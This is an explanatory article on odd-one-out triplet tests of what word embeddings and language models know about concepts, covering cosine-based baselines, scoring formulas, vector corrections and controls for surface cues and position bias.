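# Odd-one-out tests of what language models know about concepts and about themselves

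## What an odd-one-out test asks and what a right answer could show

In an odd-one-out test, a solver sees a few items and picks the one that does not belong with the others. Language teachers use the test to check vocabulary, psychologists use it to study how people group objects, and AI researchers use it to examine what computer models have learned about word meanings. The solver can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A set of three items is called a triplet. Picking the odd one out of a triplet is the same as picking the most similar pair, because the odd one is the item left over.

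Most people would pick "bat" as the odd one out of penguin, sparrow and bat, and a language model may well do the same. That answer is right if the tester had birds in mind, but a solver can reach it in different ways. It may know what a bird is, and so group the flightless penguin with the sparrow and exclude the bat even though bats fly. It may compare lists of numbers that represent the three words and find that those for penguin and sparrow are closest together. Or it may use a rule unrelated to animals, such as always picking the shortest word or the last one, both of which are "bat" here.

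A surface cue is a feature of the wording or layout that predicts the answer regardless of what the words mean. A shortcut is any way to reach the right answer without the knowledge the tester wants to measure. A solver that guesses has one chance in three of getting a single triplet right and one in 243 of getting five right in a row, so a few triplets are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. But adding more triplets does not rule out a shortcut that works on all of them.

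### Words as vectors, and two ways to test a model

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word or a longer text. Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, counted word embeddings among the most popular tools in language processing but thought their nature and limits were still poorly understood. Programs learn embeddings from text, on the principle that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Penguin" and "sparrow" both appear near words like "nest", "egg" and "beak", so training tends to give them similar vectors. Older programs such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every context. Current language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, so "bat" has a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

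The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sparrow has the vector (4, 3), penguin (3, 4) and bat (5, 0). Each has length 5. The cosine is then 24/25 = 0.96 for sparrow and penguin, 0.8 for sparrow and bat, and 0.6 for penguin and bat. A rule that keeps the closest pair together and names the leftover word answers "bat". Feathers never enter the arithmetic.

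Surface cues can also affect the vectors, which makes the routes harder to tell apart than the example suggests. Very frequent words have vectors close to a disproportionate number of others, a problem Bakarov lists as hubness, so a word's frequency can distort distances that should reflect its meaning. Spelling can distort them too. Blair, Merhav and Barry (2016), in *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations*, used a program to generate odd-one-out items and noticed that 80 per cent of the football clubs in one group had names ending in "F.C.". For most of the embeddings they tested, a name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so the shared ending made the clubs' vectors more similar regardless of what the model had learned about football. A static embedding also has only one vector for "bat", covering both the animal and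 the cricket bat, which may put it far from "sparrow" for a reason unrelated to birds.

There are two ways to test a language model with a triplet. A tester can prompt the model with the three words and an instruction, then take its choice from the text it writes or from the probability it gives each option. Or the tester can read the vectors out of the model and apply a rule like the one above. Prompting uses the whole model, and the result depends partly on how the instruction is worded. With the vector rule, the model isn't asked a question. The researcher picks the vectors and the measure of closeness, and the rule determines the odd one out.

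A model's answer when prompted can differ from the answer the rule yields when applied to its vectors. The model may answer "bat" while the rule yields "penguin", or the other way round. Neither result refutes the other, because the model may hold information that a crude rule misses, and its vectors may separate words neatly without the model using that separation when it answers. A single figure for "the model's accuracy" that mixes the two kinds of answer therefore can't be interpreted, and a reader first needs to find out which kind the experiment used.

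### From topic models to word vectors

When the odd-one-out test was first used in research on models of text, people took the test and researchers used their answers to grade the model. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topic models find groupings that make sense to readers. A topic model is a statistical program that extracts topics from a collection of documents. Each topic is a set of probabilities over words. In a task they called word intrusion, Chang and colleagues took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder, shuffled the six and asked paid online workers which word was out of place. People immediately find apple among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can do little but guess, which is a sign that the topic is incoherent. Each topic's score was the share of workers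 who found its intruder. The model that was usually best at predicting unseen text had the topics that people found hardest to make sense of.

Two details of the design matter for anyone building such a test now. The intruder had a low probability in the topic at hand but a high one in some other topic, so that workers could not pick it out just because it was rare. This controlled for a surface cue seven years before Blair and colleagues had a surface-cue problem with football clubs. Workers were also told to attend to the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling, which rules out some otherwise defensible answers.

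In *Find the word that does not belong*, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2016) used word vectors to solve odd-one-out questions. They adapted a standard language exam question (which word does not belong among apple, banana, lemon, book and orange?) and called the task outlier detection. Their pilot had eight topics, each with eight members and eight outliers that ranged from closely related to the topic to unrelated. The outliers for big cats, for example, ranged from dog and mouse to day and car. A rule based on cosine similarity picked the word whose removal left the remaining words most similar to one another. The best embeddings found the outlier in 73.4 per cent of the sets. Eight people judged eight sets each and scored 98.4 per cent, or one mistake in 64, and they made no mistakes when they could spend three minutes on the web.

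The embeddings tended to miss outliers that were related to a group's topic but weren't members of the group, such as Bundesliga among the European football teams and software among the IT companies. Distance between these vectors tracks association, which often but not always coincides with membership of a kind. The human score also depends partly on the choice of items, so "human level" on an odd-one-out test means little unless we know what the items were. Blair and colleagues, whose program drew on a far wider range of subjects, reported a human score of 68.9 per cent, even though participants could consult Wikipedia. The human score on a small hand-picked selection of their groups was 93 per cent. They attribute the lower score mainly to the breadth of knowledge that the full set requires.

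Psychologists have also used triplets with no answer key to map how people see things. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that a solver keeps them together as the third image varies. In *From photos to sketches*, participants clicked on whichever of three pictures they thought was the odd one, and the researchers gave them no strategy to avoid steering the result.

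### Most similar in what respect?

An open instruction such as "which one does not belong?" is reasonable when the purpose is to learn what people attend to. In a test with right and wrong answers it can be misleading, because the right answer depends on the criterion, which is the respect in which the items are compared, such as kind, size, use or habitat. Among penguin, sparrow and bat, the odd one out is the bat by kind but the penguin by ability to fly. A model that answers "penguin" when given no criterion may still know what a bird is.

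The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic statement of the difficulty in an essay that appeared in English in 1972 and in French translation as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He compares similarity with motion, since both need a frame of reference. Calling two things similar without one is as incomplete as saying that something is "on the left" without saying of what. One of his examples is a triplet of glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two liquids are colourless, so the red one looks like the odd one out, but to somebody who is thirsty the odd one is the acid.

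Goodman argues that counting shared properties cannot identify the most similar pair in a triplet if every class of objects counts as a property. In a world of only three objects, any two share exactly two properties, membership in the class of those two and membership in the class of all three, so every pair ties. In a world of n objects, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, and the tie remains. One can avoid it by denying that every class is a property, or by counting only the important properties, but importance depends on the purpose of the comparison, so judging similarity still requires a criterion.

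Goodman also argues that once the criterion is explicit, the word "similar" is redundant. To call a penguin and a sparrow "similar in being birds" is only to call them both birds. The question "which of these is not a bird?" has a clear answer, but it tests category membership and no longer requires a judgement of overall similarity, which is usually an improvement for a test of concept knowledge.

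The psychologist Amos Tversky turned the point into a model. In his account people hold a large store of information about any object, and a given task leads them to extract a short list of relevant features from it. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, then expressed the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights for the shared features, the features only a has and the features only b has. In the simplest case, only shared features count. For example, penguin and sparrow might share feathers, a beak and egg-laying, while sparrow and bat share flight and small size. With one point per feature, penguin and sparrow score three and sparrow and bat score two, so the bat is the odd one out. If flight counts for three points instead,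 sparrow and bat score four and the penguin is the odd one out, although the animals are the same.

Tversky gave a real example with the same structure, which he took from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close on the map, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky used this to question whether similarity behaves like distance, since two places that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. As a triplet, the example has two defensible answers, Russia if the criterion is geography and Jamaica if it is politics. A pair of static embeddings has only one cosine, so the closest-pair rule picks the same country under either criterion.

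Tversky's claim that the other items on display change which features count needs more caution. He supported it with a study in which people chose the face most like a neutral one, and changing one of the alternatives from smiling to frowning shifted their choices. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated his experiments and found an average effect of 4.75 per cent. But the shift may have occurred simply because two smiling faces split the votes of people who favour a smile. When Evers and Lakens had people rank the faces, which removes vote-splitting, no effect remained. The claim that the task selects the features does not depend on the face study, but a tester should not cite Tversky as proof that adding a fourth item will change how people see the first three.

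A reference point that bears directly on the comparison can change which item is the odd one out. In an example from *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), people saw pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and had to pick the ones most like a picture of a deer. They left out the canoe. A model that compared the three pictures without regard to the deer paired the two vehicles and left out the dog. When Born and colleagues used the deer to reweight the comparison, their model agreed with the people. Across the data, such reweighting raised accuracy by up to 15 per cent.

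The simplest remedy is to state the criterion. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used the open triplet task with two separate sets of instructions. One asked for the two items most similar in appearance, and the other asked for the two most similar conceptually, with hints about what each item is for and how one would handle it. A test for language models can do the same. The alternative is to keep the open question and use only the triplets on which people agree without being given a criterion. That gives an answer key, but a model that departs from it may either lack the concept or have chosen another criterion.

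### What knowing a concept lets a solver do

Even a well-specified triplet shows only which item a model chooses, which is not enough to show that it has a concept. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"? (2026)*, a talk abstract that has not been peer reviewed, discusses this problem alongside the same one in animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, evidence that would satisfy us in a child may be weak in a model. When a child sorts birds correctly, we assume that the child can also use the idea of a bird in many other ways, which is usually true.

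It seems safer, then, to define knowing a concept by what it lets a solver do. A solver that knows what a bird is recognizes atypical-looking birds, such as the penguin, and rejects lookalikes, such as the bat. It can switch criteria on request, answering "bat" when asked about kind and "penguin" when asked about flight. If told that sparrows have some unfamiliar organ, it can infer that penguins are more likely than bats to have it. It need not be able to recite a dictionary definition, since many people who know what a bird is could not give one. These abilities come in degrees, and a solver may have some without the others.

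By this standard, our opening triplet is a fair but limited item. It combines an atypical member with a lookalike, so a solver that considers only flight gets it wrong. But one right answer is not evidence of switching or inference. If the vectors for penguin and sparrow are the closest pair, a rule that measures the angles between vectors would also get the item right, so a right answer wouldn't show that the solver knows about birds.

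Some would object that knowledge and geometry are not competing explanations of a right answer. A language model works entirely by operations on vectors, so if it has the concept of a bird, it presumably has it as some arrangement of vectors, perhaps a region that contains the birds or a direction that divides them from the mammals. A model that answers from that arrangement would be using its concept, much as a person who answers from the state of her neurons is using hers. On this view, a high score from the vectors might be evidence that the model has the concept.

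## Answering from word vectors alone

A tester needs a vector baseline, which is the share of items a fixed rule would get right from the word vectors alone. This is needed whether or not a good arrangement of vectors counts as knowledge. If the rule scores 90 per cent and a prompted model scores 88, the result is no evidence that the model did more than compare vectors, and a claim that it knows the concept needs other support.

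For a triplet, the rule groups the two words with the highest cosine and picks the third as the odd one out. With the vectors invented earlier, that was "bat". Suppose vectors learned from ordinary text instead gave cosines of 0.62 for sparrow and bat, 0.55 for penguin and sparrow, and 0.35 for penguin and bat (also invented). This is plausible because sparrows and bats are small and live around barns, so writers use many of the same words about them, while penguins mostly appear in text about ice and sea. The rule would then group sparrow and bat and pick "penguin", which is wrong if the tester asked for the odd one out by kind.

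The rule gives only a winner, although 0.62 and 0.55 are close. A probabilistic version, the softmax choice rule, turns the three similarities into chances. For items i, j and k, the chance of choosing i and j as the most similar pair is

P(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

where s_ij is the similarity of i and j. The three exponentials here are 1.859, 1.733 and 1.419, which add up to 5.011. The odd one out is therefore the penguin with probability 0.37, the bat with 0.35 and the sparrow with 0.28.

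*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) used this formula to model how people choose among triplets of objects such as suit, flamingo and car. Its s is the dot product of vectors fitted to people's choices, and it can be well above 1. A cosine can't exceed 1, which makes the probabilities flatter. Even when two vectors are identical and the third points the opposite way, the formula gives the identical pair a probability of only 0.79. The usual remedy is to multiply all the similarities by a constant first. With a constant of ten, the three probabilities become 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The constant never changes which word gets the highest probability, but anyone comparing the probabilities with a model's has to fit it, preferably on other items.

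Suppose the training text contains many more cricket reports, so that "bat" often appears near "wicket" and "innings", and its cosine with "sparrow" drops from 0.62 to 0.50. Its cosine with "penguin" would probably drop too, but that pair already had the lowest cosine.

| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Cosine before | Chance before | Cosine after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow, bat | penguin | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
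| penguin, sparrow | bat | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| penguin, bat | sparrow | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The rule's answer is now the bat, which is correct, but the cosine between the two birds is still 0.55 and the only addition was cricket.

### Sets of more than three

Many test sets have eight members of a group and one outlier, so there is no single leftover word once we have found the closest pair. Camacho-Collados and Navigli handle this with a compactness score. For a set W of n + 1 words, the score of a word w is the average similarity among the words that remain when w is taken away:

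c(w) = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ sim(a, b), summed over all ordered pairs of different words a and b in W other than w

The word with the highest score is the answer, because removing it leaves the group whose words are most similar to each other. With three words, each removal leaves one pair, so the score is that pair's similarity, as in the rule for triplets.

There is a quicker way to get the same answer if the similarity is symmetric, as cosine is. Let T be the sum of the similarities of all pairs in the set, counting each pair once, and let t(w) be the sum of w's similarities to all the other words. Taking w away removes exactly the pairs that contain it, so

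c(w) = 2(T − t(w)) / n(n − 1)

Because T and n are the same for every word in the set, the word with the lowest total similarity to the others has the highest compactness. In the first version of the bird example, T is 1.52, and the totals are 0.90 for penguin, 0.97 for bat and 1.17 for sparrow. Penguin has the lowest total, and removing it leaves 1.52 − 0.90 = 0.62, the similarity between bat and sparrow. For a measure that isn't symmetric, such as Tversky's with unequal weights, the equivalence still holds if both t(w) and T add up the similarities in both directions.

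Both versions are in use and are easy to mix up. Gamallo defines a word's compactness as its average similarity to the others and picks the word with the lowest value. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models*, print the formula for the remaining words but also pick the lowest value. That combination selects the word closest to all the others, which in our example is the sparrow.

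Camacho-Collados and Navigli report two figures. Accuracy is the share of sets in which the outlier has the highest compactness. Outlier Position Percentage (OPP) also gives credit for near misses. To compute it, they rank the words in each set from lowest to highest compactness, number the positions from 0 to n, and divide the outlier's position by n. OPP is the average of this fraction over all sets, multiplied by 100. In a set of nine words, n is 8, so an outlier with the second-highest compactness has position 7 and contributes 87.5.

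An OPP looks more impressive than it is, because guessing gives an OPP of 50 but an accuracy of only 11 per cent for sets of nine. One set of vectors in the original study had an OPP of 93.8 and an accuracy of 73.4 per cent. These figures imply that when the rule missed, the outlier was on average a little under two places from the top. OPP adds little for triplets, since an item can only score 0, 50 or 100.

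### Why the rule works so often

Programs that learn embeddings start from which words occur near which. A common measure of this is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that both words occur in the same short stretch of text, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. Suppose "sparrow" occurs in one stretch in 10,000 and "nest" in one in 5,000. If the words occurred independently, both would appear in one stretch in 50 million. If both actually appear in one in a million, the ratio is 50 and the PMI, with natural logarithms, is 3.9.

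Bailey, Meyer and Aeron (2017), in *Word Embeddings via Tensor Factorization*, point out that many embedding methods in effect factorize a table of such values, with a row and a column for every word. Factorizing means finding short vectors, typically of 100 to 300 numbers, whose products roughly reproduce the table. Two words with similar rows then get similar vectors, even if they never occur together.

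Members of a kind tend to have similar word vectors because people write similar things about them. For example, people write about the dates and weather of months, and about the capitals and borders of countries. All the embeddings in Camacho-Collados and Navigli's study did particularly well on months and South American countries. The rule can pick out the word that isn't a month without any information about what makes something a month.

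How well word vectors do depends heavily on where the outliers come from. When Andersen, Bertelsen and colleagues (2020) picked outliers at random in *One of these words is not like the other*, every embedding scored above 97 per cent. Blair and colleagues drew outliers from three distances in a large database of facts. For a group of basketball teams, the near outliers might be American football teams, the next ones ice hockey teams, and the far ones items at least seven links away. Accuracy rose with distance. A test with random outliers therefore measures very little concept knowledge, since a rule based on 2013 word vectors would get a nearly perfect score.

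The rule can group words by association rather than by kind, as with Bundesliga among the football teams. Given car, train and road, an example from Wang and colleagues, it may well group car with road rather than with train. Changing which words a program counts as context might make this error more or less likely. In "Australian scientist discovers star with a telescope", a window of two words on each side of "discovers" contains "Australian", "scientist", "star" and "with". A grammatical analysis links "discovers" to "scientist", "star" and "telescope", which seem more informative.

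The evidence that grammatical contexts help word vectors find outliers is mixed. *Using the Outlier Detection Task to Evaluate Distributional Semantic Models* found that vectors built from such contexts tended to do better. Andersen and colleagues tested two grammatical versions of word2vec on their own set of outlier items. The better one scored 89.5 per cent against 87.0 for the best ordinary version when trained on one English corpus, but 88.0 against 88.8 when trained on the other.

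### Scores on 8-8-8 and WikiSem500

Most of the published scores come from two sets. Camacho-Collados and Navigli's pilot set, 8-8-8, has 64 items. WikiSem500, which Blair and colleagues generated by program, has 500 groups and 2,816 items in English. *Towards Robust Word Embeddings for Noisy Texts* (Doval, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) also tested word2vec and fastText, a program that builds word vectors partly from fragments of spelling. The table gives the range of accuracies in each study, in per cent. All the studies used static embeddings, so the figures are of historical interest and are little evidence about the vectors inside current language models.

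| Study | Embeddings | 8-8-8 | WikiSem500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camacho-Collados and Navigli | word2vec, GloVe | 40.6 to 73.4 | |
| Blair and colleagues | word2vec, GloVe | | 22.6 to 57.7 |
| Bailey and colleagues | word2vec and three factorization methods | | 37.3 to 43.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | six programs | 50.0 to 60.9 | 10.6 to 15.1 |
| Doval and colleagues | word2vec, fastText | 59.4 to 65.6 | 49.0 to 53.8 |
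| Andersen and colleagues | word2vec and variants, means of ten runs | 62.5 to 75.8 | |

Much of the spread in these wide ranges comes from factors other than how well an embedding captures concepts, such as the training text. Blair and colleagues tested the same variant of word2vec trained on two different sets of text. On words that all their embeddings contained, it scored 27.4 per cent when trained on Google News and 55.9 per cent when trained on Wikipedia and newswire. They suspect that the Google News text did not cover many of the niche subjects in the set. A language model that scored 45 per cent on these items would be well above the vector baseline if the tester used the Google News vectors, but well below it if the tester used the others.

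A static embedding has no vector for a word that was absent from its training text, and how a test handles missing words can also determine whether an item is scored as correct. Andersen and colleagues found that the original script for 8-8-8 used a vector of zeros, which has a similarity of 0 to everything. This usually makes its total the lowest, so the script counted a missing outlier as a correct answer. They changed the script to count such items as failures. Blair and colleagues instead dropped missing words and ran a separate comparison on shared vocabulary. When Doval and colleagues replaced about half the words in 8-8-8 with misspellings, word2vec's score fell from 59.4 to 22.8 per cent. FastText can build a vector for any string, but its score still fell from 65.6 to 31.7 per cent.

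A tester can catch some of these problems by running random vectors through the same program. Bailey and colleagues did this on WikiSem500, and the random vectors scored 27.7 per cent, where guessing among nine words would give 11. Dropping missing words could explain part of that, because shorter lists are easier to guess. It could not explain the random vectors' OPP of 61, because guessing gives 50 for a list of any length. The "F.C." problem may be one cause, since names that share a word get similar vectors even when the word vectors are random. Word2vec scored 37.3 per cent in the same study, which is about 26 points above guessing but only about 10 above the random vectors.

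Wang and colleagues report accuracies close to guessing on WikiSem500 but OPPs between 82 and 86, so the outlier usually ranked near the top, with another word in first place. They gave all words that occurred fewer than ten times the same vector, which could easily make a rare group member look like the outlier.

The choice of test items also affects the scores. 8-8-8 is so small that one item is worth 1.6 points, and even if we treat the items as independent, a score of 73 per cent has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Some of its words are also very rare: Andersen and colleagues counted only 17 occurrences of "Nestlé" and 27 of "Alpina" in a training corpus of some three billion words. WikiSem500 has errors in its answer key, such as a group of airplanes in which the intended outlier is the Mitsubishi F-1, a combat aircraft. For their own set, Andersen and colleagues chose frequent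 single words with one meaning, in 25 groups such as Greek gods, where the outliers range from Cupid and Odysseus to Atlanta. The best ordinary word2vec vectors found 88.8 per cent of these outliers. Much of the earlier shortfall therefore seems to have come from the choice of words, and even old vectors seem to be a strong baseline on clean items.

### What distorts cosine similarity

Some of the rule's errors come from the shape of the vector space. *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (2017) summarizes two findings about embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe. The vectors have a large average, so they all lean in one direction. Once that average is subtracted, most of the remaining variation lies in about eight of the several hundred dimensions.

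A shared direction raises every cosine, but by different amounts, so it can change which word the rule removes. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a common part of length 2 and a part of its own at right angles to it. For words a and b, the own parts have length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.3. For word c, the own part has length 0.5 and is unrelated to the other two. The full vectors then have a cosine of 0.65 for a and b, but 0.69 for c with either of them. The rule therefore keeps c and removes a or b, although a and b are the only pair with anything in common beyond the shared part. A word like c, which has little direction of its own, is close to every other word and so becomes a hub, as very frequent words often do.

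Word frequency can also affect the answer through the few dominant dimensions. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) describes work by Mu and Viswanath which found that a few leading principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, strongly influence word vectors. If these components encode how common a word is, two common words will look similar whatever they mean. Given two common words and a rare one, the rule would then tend to pick the rare word, and it would be right whenever that word happened to be the intended outlier.

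In language models that compute a new vector for each context, the imbalance can be far more extreme. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined models including BERT and GPT-2 and found that a few "rogue" dimensions, often just one to three, dominate cosine similarity. Suppose three vectors have first entries of 30, 30 and 10, and the rest of each vector has length 5. If the rest of the first vector is at right angles to the rest of the second, their cosine is still 0.97. If the first and third vectors match in everything but the first entry, their cosine is 0.96, slightly lower because of that one entry.

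Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the dimensions that dominate similarity differ markedly from those that matter for the model's behaviour. Uncorrected cosine similarity can therefore be a poor guide to what the model can use, and the resulting low baseline makes the prompted model look better by comparison.

### Correcting the vectors

The mildest correction is centring: take the average of a large vocabulary's vectors and subtract it from each one. In the example of a, b and c, this removes the common part, and the cosines become 0.3, 0 and 0, so the rule correctly names c. Mu and Viswanath go further in *All-but-the-Top* (2017). After centring, they compute the principal components and remove the leading ones from every vector:

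v′ = (v − μ) − Σ (u_i · (v − μ)) u_i, summed over i = 1 to D

Here μ is the average vector, u_1 to u_D are the top components, each of length 1, and the researcher chooses D. The dot product measures how far the vector extends along a component, and the subtraction removes that part. The researcher can check the result by recomputing the components. None should now account for a disproportionate share of the variation.

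Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization to correct for rogue dimensions. This subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that an entry's weight depends on how unusual it is for that dimension. Whitening, which *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) applies to sentence vectors, also removes the correlations between dimensions. It may overcorrect, because it gives directions that are mostly noise as much weight as informative ones. Scaling each vector to length 1 leaves cosines unchanged and matters only for dot products or averages.

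The averages and components should be computed from thousands of ordinary words, never from the test items. Three centred vectors span at most two dimensions, so removing two components computed from a single triplet would leave only zeros. Computing them from the whole test set is a less obvious mistake. If half the items are animals and half are vehicles, the top component may well be the difference between animals and vehicles, and removing it would destroy the information the rule depends on. Even the leading components of a large vocabulary may hold more than frequency, so a tester should report the score both with and without the correction.

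### Choosing vectors for a fair baseline

If the tester picks vectors that were bound to fail, the baseline is weak by design. The tester should try at least two static embeddings trained on large, varied text that covers the subjects in the items. The tester should also consider window size. In Andersen and colleagues' tests, it made little difference to groups based on meaning, but narrow windows did much better on groups based on part of speech. On one corpus, skip-gram, a variant of word2vec, scored 73 per cent on these groups with a window of two and 54 per cent with a window of ten. If the odd word in an item is also the only verb, vectors trained with a narrow window will find it. FastText calls for similar caution because it gives similar vectors to words with similar spellings.

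The comparison should also include the tested model's own vectors. The model has an input embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word) and computes a new vector at every layer after that. It is safer to try every layer, because the last one is used to predict the next token and may not be the best for this comparison. For words that the model splits into several tokens, one can use the average vector or the last one. Each word should go through the model separately. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector for the last word of a list contains information about the earlier words, so the result would depend on their order. A short neutral sentence, such as "I saw a bat", may give better vectors than the bare word, but "A bat is a mammal" gives away the answer.

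These choices give dozens of combinations of embedding, layer and correction, and picking the best one on the test items would make the baseline too strong. On 100 items, the score of a rule with a true accuracy of 60 per cent has a standard error of about five points, so the best score among several dozen such rules would probably be well above 60. The fair procedure is to choose the combination on separate items of the same type and then run it once on the test. The rule itself should stay fixed, because once a researcher fits vectors to human choices, as in VICE, the score no longer shows what text alone provides.

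Comparing a model with static vectors also tests something different from comparing it with its own vectors. A model that clearly beats the best static baseline has done something that a simple rule applied to static vectors cannot, though it may still have used a surface cue. If a rule applied to vectors from the model's own later layers does as well as the prompted model, the result is harder to interpret, because those vectors may already reflect what the model has learned about birds.

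## Finding surface cues in the words, the order and the answer format

A model that beats every vector baseline may still have answered from a surface cue. A cue raises the model's score only if it predicts the answer key and the model responds to it. If the intended answers are mostly short words, the tester can rewrite the triplets. If the model tends to pick the last word, the tester can't change that, but can order the words so that picking it does no better than guessing.

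### Cues in the words

The easiest check is to answer the whole test with a one-line rule, such as "pick the shortest word" or "pick the rarest word", and count the right answers. On 90 triplets, guessing gets about 30 right, with a standard error of about 4.5, so a rule that gets 45 right reveals a cue. A rule that gets only 12 right also reveals one, because a solver could beat guessing by avoiding the word the rule picks. Another rule to try is "pick the word whose length is least like the others", since the odd word may be the longest in some triplets and the shortest in others.

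To remove a frequency cue, the tester can choose triplets so that the odd word is the rarest in a third of them, the most common in another third and in between in the rest. The tester can balance length in the same way. In penguin, sparrow and bat, the odd word is the shortest, and adding robin, hawk and butterfly, where it is the longest, offsets that. Matching the three words in every triplet for frequency or length is stricter, but suitable words run out sooner. Frequency counts can also mislead when a word is ambiguous, since a count for "bat" includes cricket bats. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), a preprint about a signalling game with object names, avoided this by using frequency figures for one sense of each word.

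Spelling can give the answer away when the question names a category. "Which of these is not a bird: blackbird, hummingbird or bat?" can be answered without any knowledge of animals, because "bat" is the only option that doesn't contain "bird". A program can search for such overlaps, and Huynh did not allow any object's name to appear inside the text of an answer option, even by coincidence. Definitions can also leak the answer. Huynh planned to show one beside each object but dropped them after an audit found 206 leaks across 174 items.

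Part of speech is simpler to control. The tester should run a part-of-speech tagger over the words and keep only one class, as Huynh did with a pool of 1,118 nouns. The words should also match in number and capitalization.

When the tester reads the answer from probabilities, words with more tokens tend to score lower, because a word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives "bat", a single token, a probability of 0.10, and gives "penguin" 0.08 for its first token and 0.99 for its second. The log probabilities add up to −2.30 for "bat" and −2.54 for "penguin", so "bat" scores higher. If we average over tokens instead, "penguin" scores higher, at −1.27, because its second token is almost certain given the first. Averaging therefore replaces a bias towards words with few tokens with a bias towards words whose later tokens are predictable.

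Huynh's main rule subtracts the word's log-probability after a neutral prompt, which shows the same options without the puzzle:

score(o) = log P(o | prompt) − log P(o | neutral prompt)

For a triplet, the neutral prompt could list the three words and ask for any one of them. In Huynh's data, the neutral-prompt rule, the plain sum and the average picked the same option only about 60 per cent of the time. A result that holds under only one of these rules is weak. The tester can also use only words with equal token counts, counted within the actual prompt because a leading space can change the count.

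### Position and answer letter

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's score depends on the position of the right answer. They used a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question and put every right answer at A, then at B, and so on. A model without position bias would score the same each time. The table gives the gap in score between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for four of their eight models.

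| Model | Answer only | Answer only, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models and models that reason before answering are less susceptible to surface cues, but neither size nor reasoning guarantees immunity. GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese when it reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues conclude that models with an extended thinking mode are almost immune, although their multiple-choice evidence for this comes from two DeepSeek models.

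The number of options can also affect position bias. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) divides the accuracy at the worst position by the accuracy at the best, so 1 means no bias. Two small image-and-text models scored at least 0.85 with two options but as low as 0.56 with three or four. A model that shows little bias on pairs may therefore still be biased on triplets.

In Li and colleagues' design, the first option is always A, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system with the same problem. It chose D, the last option, for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected. The developers asked each question three times with the option texts in different slots and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy on their development questions from 0.854 to 0.902. This reduced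 the bias but didn't show whether it came from the letter or the position, since D was still last every time. The accuracy gain came from only two changed answers.

A triplet is small enough to separate position bias from letter bias completely. The tester presents all six orders of the three words with the positions labelled A, B, C, then again with B, C, A, and again with C, A, B. In these 18 prompts, each word appears twice in every combination of position and letter. Accuracy by position, averaged over letters, then shows position bias, and accuracy by letter, averaged over positions, shows letter bias.

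*Hearing the Order* (2025) mentions only rotating the list, which takes fewer prompts than testing every order. Three rotations put each word of a triplet in each position once, but if the list starts as penguin, sparrow, bat, "sparrow" never comes directly before "penguin". With triplets, it is usually worth testing all six orders.

Balancing the word order doesn't remove a model's position bias. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60 per cent of the triplets and picks the last word for the rest. If the odd word is always last, the model scores 100 per cent. Averaged over all six orders, it scores 73 per cent, the same as a solver that knows 60 per cent and guesses the rest. A stricter score counts a triplet only if the model gets it right in all six orders. This model would then score 60 per cent, and a solver that guessed every answer would pass only one triplet in 729 on average. It is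 best to report both scores and to base the standard error on the number of triplets, because six answers about the same three words aren't independent.

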